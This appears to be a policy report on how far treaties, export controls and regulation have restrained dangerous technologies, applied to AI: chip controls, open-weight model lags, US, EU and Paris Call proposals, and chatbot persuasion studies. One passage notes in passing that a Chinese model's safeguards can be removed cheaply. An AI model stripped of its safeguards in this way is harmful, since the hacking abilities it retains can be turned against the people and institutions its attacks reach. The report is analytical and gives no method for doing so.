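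### Nuclear weapons and the treaty against their spread

Nuclear weapons spread much less than people once feared. In 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might by the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts nine countries with nuclear weapons and notes that dozens more have the money and skill to build them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that countries always adopt a technology that offers a large military advantage.

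One possible cause is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and now has about 190 members. In the bargain that the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes, five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology. The other members promised not to seek the bomb, and they must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

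The inspections have a mixed record. In 1991, after the Gulf War, coalition forces found that Iraq, an NPT member, had a weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than enough for one bomb. The IAEA then began looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones. It still largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007, but it helped expose nuclear activities in North Korea and Iran. No country has built a nuclear weapon while an NPT member under these safeguards, and North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test.

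Sceptics reply that most members never wanted a bomb. Sweden, for example, could have built one by the late 1950s, but its leaders came to think that a small arsenal would be expensive and might draw the country into a war, and the public turned against the idea. Sweden gave up the programme and signed the NPT in 1968. Simply comparing members with non-members would wrongly credit the treaty with a decision Sweden had mostly made before signing.

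CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains how researchers have tried to deal with this. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used a better design:

1. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its characteristics.
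2. They paired members with non-members that looked similar on this estimate and on other variables.
3. They compared how often the two groups pursued nuclear weapons.

The estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for countries outside the treaty and 1.14% for members. If the treaty caused the whole difference, it reduced the annual probability by about 5.5 percentage points.

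Matching controls only for what researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. If two countries look alike but only one privately wants nuclear weapons, that one may stay outside the treaty, and researchers will mistake the effect of its ambition for an effect of non-membership. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, though smaller ones could still exaggerate it. Comparing members with non-members also misses the treaty's effect on all countries at once. Egypt, for instance, might want a bomb more if its neighbours had no treaty obligations.

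The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can say by how much. The United States and the Soviet Union also pressured their allies not to acquire the weapons, and countries that feared a neighbour was violating the treaty responded with sanctions or bombing.

### Do treaties usually work?

Most treaties have a weaker record. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of the effects of treaties among more than two countries. They found 224 quantitative studies, as Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no measurable effect on average.

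Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that, outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Arrangements for complaints, oversight or transparency made no clear difference. Treaties negotiated in large forums also tended to achieve less, perhaps because negotiators had to weaken the terms until everyone could accept them.

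The average hides large differences. It includes failures, but also the Montreal Protocol, which nearly eliminated CFCs. And a study that finds no effect may have too little data to detect one. The method adds another difficulty. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the researchers converted each result to a *Z-statistic*:

*Z = estimated effect / standard error*

The standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate and usually shrinks with more data. A small effect in a huge dataset can therefore have a higher *Z* than a large effect in a small one. Trade economists have unusually good data, which might partly explain why trade treaties appear to work better than others.

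Selection can also make treaties look less or more effective than they are. Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments signed to win diplomatic favour and faced few consequences for breaking their promises. If so, part of the result reflects which governments signed. Conversely, countries may agree to penalties only when they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

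Inspections probably work when somebody else is willing to punish cheats. That would explain why the NPT, which relies on inspections and has no penalties of its own, seems to contradict the finding that transparency does little. Voluntary rules can lack both inspections and outside punishment. In 2010, the World Health Organization adopted a code to stop rich countries from recruiting too many health workers from poor ones. Four years later, most people interviewed in four rich countries reported no significant policy changes as a direct result of the code, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*.

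### Which climate policies worked?

National policies are easier to compare because there are so many. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They first searched for sudden falls in a country's emissions from buildings, electricity, industry or transport, compared with similar countries and after allowing for economic growth, population and weather. They then looked for policies adopted or tightened within about two years of each fall. Most researchers work in the opposite order, choosing a policy and then looking for its effect.

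The team found 69 large falls in emissions, averaging 19.4%, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. Britain, for example, set a minimum carbon price for power producers in 2013, and its emissions from electricity dropped sharply in 2015 and 2016. But Britain had also subsidised renewable energy, tightened pollution standards and announced a phase-out of coal power, so the carbon price was not the only cause.

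Of the falls in emissions that were matched to policies, about 70% followed two or more policies, and most kinds of policy did better in combination. Emissions from buildings fell about 32% when governments combined bans and phase-outs of fossil-fuel heating with other policies, but only 13% when they used them alone. Taxes were the main exception and often worked alone. Carbon prices were less reliable in developing countries, partly because governments set them too low (OECD, *What works*, 2025).

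The 63 successes found across 1,500 climate policies do not imply that 96% of the policies failed, because several policies often share one success and the method can detect only falls in emissions of at least 4.5% to 13%, depending on the case. A policy that cuts emissions by 2% is useful but would not be detected.

Some of the matches may also be coincidences. The 41 countries and four sectors make 164 combinations, with about nine policies each over 25 years. If policies arrived at random, a period of two years either side of any date would contain 1.46 policies on average, and the chance of at least one would be

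*1 − e^(−1.46) ≈ 77%*

The actual figure was 91%, which is not much higher. Real policies cluster, so this calculation is only a rough guide. The evidence that emissions fell is therefore stronger than the evidence about which policy caused the drop.

Even the successes were small compared with what governments had promised. Stechemesser and colleagues calculated that if all 41 countries achieved one average-sized fall in every sector before 2030, they would close only 26% of the gap between expected emissions and the goals of the Paris Agreement.

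### How far the lessons carry over to AI

People disagree about which past technologies AI resembles. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and printing always spread in the end. The Ottoman Empire, for example, went without a printing press until 1727, when it adopted one. Harrison replies that scattered inventors developed electricity, while a handful of very rich companies build the most capable AI, so governments have different forces to restrain. Which comparison fits better depends on the outcome. Office use of AI looks more like electricity, while the release of one dangerous model depends on few producers, as the supply of CFCs did.

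CFCs and reactors were easier to control because they had few producers and visible factories. Developers also need large data centres to train the most capable AI models, but Korzekwa points out that an inspector may struggle to tell whether one is training a model or updating a search engine. Once a developer publishes a trained model, a government trying to stop it from crossing borders faces the same difficulty as the officials who tried to contain PGP.

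Restraint was easier when the people who had to hold back lost little. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and no company stood to earn the trillions that geoengineering might save. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create. *Paths Untaken* notes that states often dropped weapons projects that needed years of work before producing anything useful, whereas AI developers can sell each improvement along the way. Korzekwa observed in 2023 that the sums at stake in his cases were large compared with AI funding of about $100 billion a year. Companies now invest several times as much, so the comparison gives less reason to expect restraint in AI.

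Scientists had the most influence early, when few people's careers or profits depended on a technology. Harrison concludes that the best time for protests against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities had a larger role. It is too late for a taboo on all AI research, but scientists could still agree to avoid a risky new branch before companies build products around it. A norm against breaking safety rules can also form later. Korzekwa notes that a chief executive who built a reactor without permission would be ruined, and thinks the world would be much safer if people felt the same way about building AI against regulations.

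Enforcement should also work for AI where governments can detect violations and can withhold something in response, such as trade or grants. Agreements that nobody can check may fail, as when the Soviet Union secretly continued its bioweapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

Partial success helps more with some AI outcomes than with others. Two badly run reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that halves their number removes about half the risk. The harm from AI-written scam messages also grows roughly with their number. But Korzekwa warns that if a single very capable system could cause a global disaster, controls as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

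## Who holds levers over AI today, and how firm is their grip?

AI products depend on a long supply chain. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, a few companies design and manufacture the chips, and thousands build applications on models trained on those chips. A government can regulate somebody at every step, but at some steps people can get around the rule within minutes. In the table below, the market shares come from *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer by the Institute for Law & AI, and the times in the last column are rough estimates.

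| Step | Main actors | What they could refuse or require | Way round it, and how long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use | Refuse to sell or service machines | Build a rival machine: many years |
| Chips | TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips; Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design | Refuse buyers; add monitoring to chips | Smuggle or rent chips: weeks or months. Make comparable ones: years |
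| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Check who customers are; report large training runs; cut off access | Rent in another country: days or weeks |
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Withhold a model; refuse requests; admit outside testers | Wait for an open-weight model of similar ability: about three to seven months |
| Open-weight developers | Roughly ten, with Chinese companies in the lead | Withhold the next model; restrict its licence | Keep using existing copies: no delay |
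| Application makers | Thousands | Restrict uses; verify ages; report failures | Switch applications: minutes |
| Platforms | A few in each market | Limit reach; refuse sales; check buyers | Move to another platform: minutes or days |

Chips are a good place to intervene because a supplier can keep them from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Officials can also measure how many operations a chip performs per second. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power, and satellites can spot some of these centres. Few enough companies make the chips that a regulator can watch all of them.

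Chip rules are blunt, however, because the same chip can help to design a weapon or model the climate, and the seller can't tell which. The rules also work only while dangerous abilities require a lot of computing power, and developers may learn to produce the same abilities with far fewer chips.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power from their data centres, can act faster than chip makers. They charge by use, so they already measure how much computing each customer consumes, and they can cut a customer off at once. The three largest are American, so one government has authority over all three. But customers can move to a provider abroad, and close monitoring could expose customers' trade secrets or let officials punish companies they dislike.

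Application makers know the most about how people use a model. A hospital can measure how often its diagnostic software is wrong, and the US Food and Drug Administration already regulates medical devices. But many industries and agencies are involved, so a chatbot that answers questions about both health and insurance might face two sets of rules that conflict.

Online platforms, including shops, social networks and sites for hiring casual workers, are often the last place where a harm can be stopped. A language model cannot obtain a chemical without a seller or reach a mass audience without a social network. But large platforms process billions of transactions and often cannot tell whether AI was involved. A screening system that wrongly flags one transaction in a thousand would inconvenience a million customers for every billion transactions.

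### What chip export controls have achieved

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules before partly relaxing them. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. In January 2026 the government began considering applications case by case, and it approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

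Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without explanation that the company had stopped shipping them. The Chinese government wants to depend less on American technology and had withheld approval for large-scale imports, so about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If all ten approved buyers had received that many, they would have 100,000 in total, a sixth of the number in storage.

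An H200 can therefore reach a Chinese data centre legally only if the US government licenses the sale, Nvidia ships the chip and the Chinese government lets it in. This makes the effect of the American controls hard to measure, because refusing a licence changes little if the Chinese government would keep most H200s out anyway. A refusal mattered more when Chinese companies could import as many as they could buy.

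The controls also had a large gap, because Chinese companies could use the chips without importing them by renting computing power in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs the controls, addressed this with a rule it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, four years after the first controls. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to data centres that sell "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American, because the agency fears that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out these terms.

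Enforcement depends on officials who do not all want the same thing. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, to stop the companies from buying through subsidiaries. It suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

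Even controls that keep chips out of China may not keep Chinese models far behind. In January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with roughly the same capability. GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many.

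This does not prove that the controls failed. Later developers usually need less computing power because they can learn from earlier ones, and nobody knows what Moonshot would have built with unlimited chips. But a large gap in computing power need not produce a large gap in ability. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests that the shortage may even have led another Chinese company, DeepSeek, to find more efficient methods.

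Major Chinese developers have also used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models and reproduce their abilities, according to federal investigators cited in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Chip controls can't stop this. American developers are better placed to do so, since they can see who is using their models.

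How well the controls work also depends on the outcome. They have not kept Chinese developers more than several months behind the best American models. They have probably done more to limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, because each copy needs chips the whole time it runs. They may achieve less over time, since they give China a reason to invest in its own chip industry, although some analysts think this fear is exaggerated.

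### How many months open-weight models trail

A frontier developer that withholds a dangerous ability delays others from getting it by roughly as long as the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high:

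*lag = today's date − date when a closed model first reached that score*

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and lagged by 177 days. Without the Chinese models, the open-weight lag would have been about twelve weeks longer.

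By this measure, the lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Lags measured on release day, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. The closed models may also have been ready before the public could use them, which would make the true lag longer.

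Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, compared how long a task each kind of model could complete and put the lag at about 4.4 months.

The type of test makes a larger difference. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the questions. The longer figure may therefore be the better guide to how open-weight models handle unfamiliar work.

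The lag also varies between abilities, and cyberattack ability is the most closely watched. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on British and American tests of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when Moonshot published it. For Epoch AI, Barry used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to estimate that open-weight models are 6-7 months behind in cyber ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

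Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later reported that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated computer networks. The public could download Kimi in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

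The House committees reject the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their main example is a Zhipu model that an American developer tested in September. It could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had seemed too dangerous for general release. But five months is well within AISI's range, so the example challenges the word "safely" more than the estimate of the lag. The committees add that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

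A rule binding only American frontier developers would therefore delay public access to a dangerous ability by several months. A longer delay would require the leading open-weight developers to hold back too, and most of them are under the Chinese government's authority. That government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would affect the spread of open-weight models more than any law Congress is likely to pass, though on Raschka's figures American developers would supply a similar model about three months later.

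### How widely people use Chinese models

Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures exaggerate Chinese models' share of overall use, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for cheap models and its data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Google directly.

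*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one of several companies that run open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks' relative scale, because its figure is several months newer and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT.

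The House committees studied three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The companies chose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

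This leaves the US government with few of its usual levers, because there is no payment to block or shipment to stop. The committees compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Downloaded models are harder for inspectors to find than radios on towers, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, whose buyers may never learn where it came from.

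The committees recommend that suppliers list the models inside their products, and that the government bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. The restrictions are feasible because the government can set terms for what it buys, but it could not enforce those terms without the lists. A wider ban looks less likely. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined it. Congress has instead advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would rely on substitution, giving companies a good alternative instead of forbidding the models they already use.

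These measures could reduce American companies' dependence on China, but they would do much less to prevent attacks. In September and October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on DeepSeek would not have prevented this, since a criminal can download the model from anywhere.

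### Rules, proposals and ideas

US states have passed far more AI law than Congress. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The most important for frontier developers are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with civil penalties for violations that can reach $1 million in California. *Mapping AI Policy* describes the two laws as the start of a national standard, because the same few companies must follow both. However, the laws mostly require disclosure and do not let a state block a dangerous model.

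The European Union's AI Act goes further, but much of it does not apply yet. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These postponed duties are therefore a very weak lever on an outcome with a deadline in 2027.

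Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws. Their other requirements differ, so different things would have to change before each could be adopted and enforced.

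| Proposal | What it would add | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Enough votes in Congress; a regulator with staff who can test models |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The same, plus an agreed test of what is safe enough to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The same, plus more than one Republican backer and a way to measure the growth of capabilities |
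| Paris Call | Outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common risk limits and more signatories |
| US–China guardrails | Undecided | Written terms that each side can check |

The three American proposals will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would then have to introduce them again. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 of its 100 votes, so sponsors would have to win over some of the other party. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have begun until mid-2028.

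A regulator in the Commerce Department might also face pressure from above. The department already runs the chip export controls, and Kessler's reported push for faster approvals shows how its leaders can weaken a control without changing the law. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the regulator a fixed budget and a head the president could not easily fire, though the courts might object to restrictions on firing.

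Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The call promises outside testing only "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company that signed could lose customers to Google or Meta if it delays a model for testing, so it has a reason to decide that testing is seldom appropriate.

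The talks between the United States and China involve the two most important governments but have produced even less in writing. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. After an earlier summit in September, the two governments did announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which could help in an emergency even if they never agree on limits.

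Some levers are still only ideas. Researchers have proposed building monitors into chips so that regulators could detect large training runs without seeing a company's secrets. The United States and China could use such monitors to check each other's compliance with a future agreement, as inspections do for nuclear treaties, but nobody has yet shown that the monitors would work well enough. Others have suggested requiring developers to get a licence for the largest training runs, or to pay into a common fund for victims of a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do.

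The US government could revive reporting requirements for large computing clusters more easily than it could introduce on-chip monitors, which still need an engineering solution. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the owners of large clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The Trump administration repealed the order, but a future president could restore it quickly because cloud companies already collect most of the information.

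### Does concentration make AI easier to govern?

Many proposals rely on there being only a few companies at the top of the supply chain. A regulator can watch five developers more closely than 500. Large companies can also afford lawyers and safety staff, and they have reputations to lose. Rules are harder to enforce in an industry of many companies. If new companies can enter easily, a rule that binds only the established ones may drive customers to less careful suppliers.

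The opposing view is that a few rich companies can stop governments from making the rules. The legal scholar Tim Wu argues that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. Governments that see AI as a contest with China may also protect their biggest companies as national champions. Costly rules can themselves make an industry more concentrated, because small companies struggle to pay for compliance.

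The chip controls are evidence for both views. Washington could restrict China's supply in 2022 because nearly all advanced AI chips came from a few companies in the United States and allied countries. But one of those companies, Nvidia, then worked to loosen the restriction. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, lobbied for months before the government eased its policy on the H200 chip. His lobbying may not have been decisive, since Trump had also been negotiating with Xi.

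The two views are compatible because they concern different parts of a policy's expected effect, *q × R(L)*, which is the chance of adoption multiplied by the effect once adopted. Concentration tends to raise *R(L)* and lower *q*. Suppose a testing rule would cut the risk of some harm by 20 percentage points in an industry of five companies, but by only 5 points in an industry of 500, where many would escape inspection. If the five companies lobby so well that the rule has a 10% chance of passing, its expected effect is 2 points. If the 500 cannot organise and the rule has a 50% chance, its expected effect is larger, at 2.5 points.

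How far companies lower *q* depends on how much the rule would cost them. California and New York both regulated the largest AI developers, but they did so by requiring disclosure, which *Mapping AI Policy* counts among the least controversial kinds of rule. A law like the MONITOR Act, which would let officials stop a release, threatens much more revenue, so developers have more reason to fight it.

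Concentration also affects safety directly. With many developers, one may notice a fault that another missed, and a single company's mistake does less damage. But competition adds pressure to cut corners on safety. The balance can differ at each step of the supply chain, so a government could keep the chokepoint in chips while encouraging competition among the companies that build applications.

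## How far could policy change AI-generated misinformation?

Misinformation is false or misleading material, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. AI can add to the problem in several ways, and different people control each one. The table lists five outcomes for the 2028 US presidential election.

| Part of the problem | Outcome in 2028 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Making false material | Anyone with a good home computer can fake a convincing clip of a candidate | Robust |
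| Reach | Instagram recommends an unlabelled fake of a candidate to ten million people | Actor-dependent |
| Effect on belief | People who talk at length with a campaign's chatbot move several points towards its candidate | Robust |
| Trust in true material | A quarter of voters dismiss a genuine clip of a candidate as fake | Coordination-dependent |
| Chatbot errors | A leading chatbot gives misleading answers to more than a tenth of questions about how to vote | Actor-dependent |

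The first outcome is robust to policy because capable open-weight models are already on private computers. Recent elections and experiments provide most of the evidence on the other four.

### AI in the 2024 and 2026 campaigns

Researchers found little sign that deepfakes distorted the elections of 2024, though many people had feared they would. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in those elections, collected by WIRED magazine. Half were not meant to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin group, looked for TikTok accounts impersonating parties or candidates in five elections in 2024 and 2025. It also warned against overestimating threats to online debate, since these were limited in number, but noted that influence operations linked to Russia were becoming more sophisticated.

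Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The ratio is so large partly because they spent at most about $62,000 in the earlier cycle. Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the ads. Ridout and Franz put the total at $80 million in early October, or about $470,000 per ad (2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*).

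These figures measure how hard campaigns pushed the ads, not how many voters the ads misled. An AI-generated ad need not be false, since a campaign may use a video model just because it is cheaper than a film crew. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect on the vote was still unknown in late October.

The campaigns paid for this reach, so a rule about what Instagram recommends would hardly have affected it. Federal law also bars broadcasters from censoring candidates' own ads, although they can reject ads from outside groups. The reach of paid political fakes therefore depends more on legislators than on platforms' recommendation algorithms.

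### What a conversation with AI does to beliefs

Chatbots can shift political views more than ads usually do. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people gave their views of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then exchanged messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to promote one of them. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026).

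A shift on a scale doesn't always change a vote, so Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the same comparison for Mark Carney showed a difference of about 8 points.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes chatbots persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, across 707 political issues. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But the same prompt made some models less accurate. One version of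 GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under that prompt and 78% under others. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages customised for each reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The evidence so far gives little support to the popular fear of propaganda fitted to each voter's psychology. AI's greater advantage is that it can cheaply supply any number of people with a long stream of relevant claims.

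Speed and volume also explain why AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI with professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

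Most of the effect fades. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month. When Hackenburg's team recontacted participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

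The effect on a whole electorate also depends on how many people have such conversations:

*average shift = share of voters reached × shift per person reached*

If a campaign got 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot, average opinion would shift by about 0.26 points at first (0.02 × 12.9) and by 0.04 points some months later. Even the smaller shift could matter in a race as close as Florida's in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of almost six million, though a rival's chatbot might cancel it out. The 2% figure may be too high, because the conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes and the participants were paid volunteers.

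Few policies would reduce the conversation's effect on people who do have it. Leading developers could forbid political persuasion, but campaigns could use an open-weight model instead. In the 2025 experiments, researchers paired a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second model trained to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. The second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI could have refused to help, but a good open model could presumably pick the replies too.

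### Is demand the real cause?

Many researchers doubt that AI matters much, because they think demand and political elites drive misinformation. People look for claims that favour their side, and they could already find more than they had time to read. A few of those claims spread widely, mostly because prominent politicians promote them. After the 2020 US presidential election, for example, Trump falsely said he had won, and the claim reached almost everyone in the country without AI.

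If this view is right, AI-made falsehoods mostly replace ordinary ones. A rule that removed every deepfake would then have little effect on what people believe. The 2024 evidence fits this view, and so does the weak effect of political advertising in general, which Vargiu and Nai say shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

The persuasion experiments are evidence against one part of the argument, that people accept only what suits them. In the first two of the 2026 experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a human. Conversations could also reach people who never went looking for political claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk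 to general-purpose chatbots every week.

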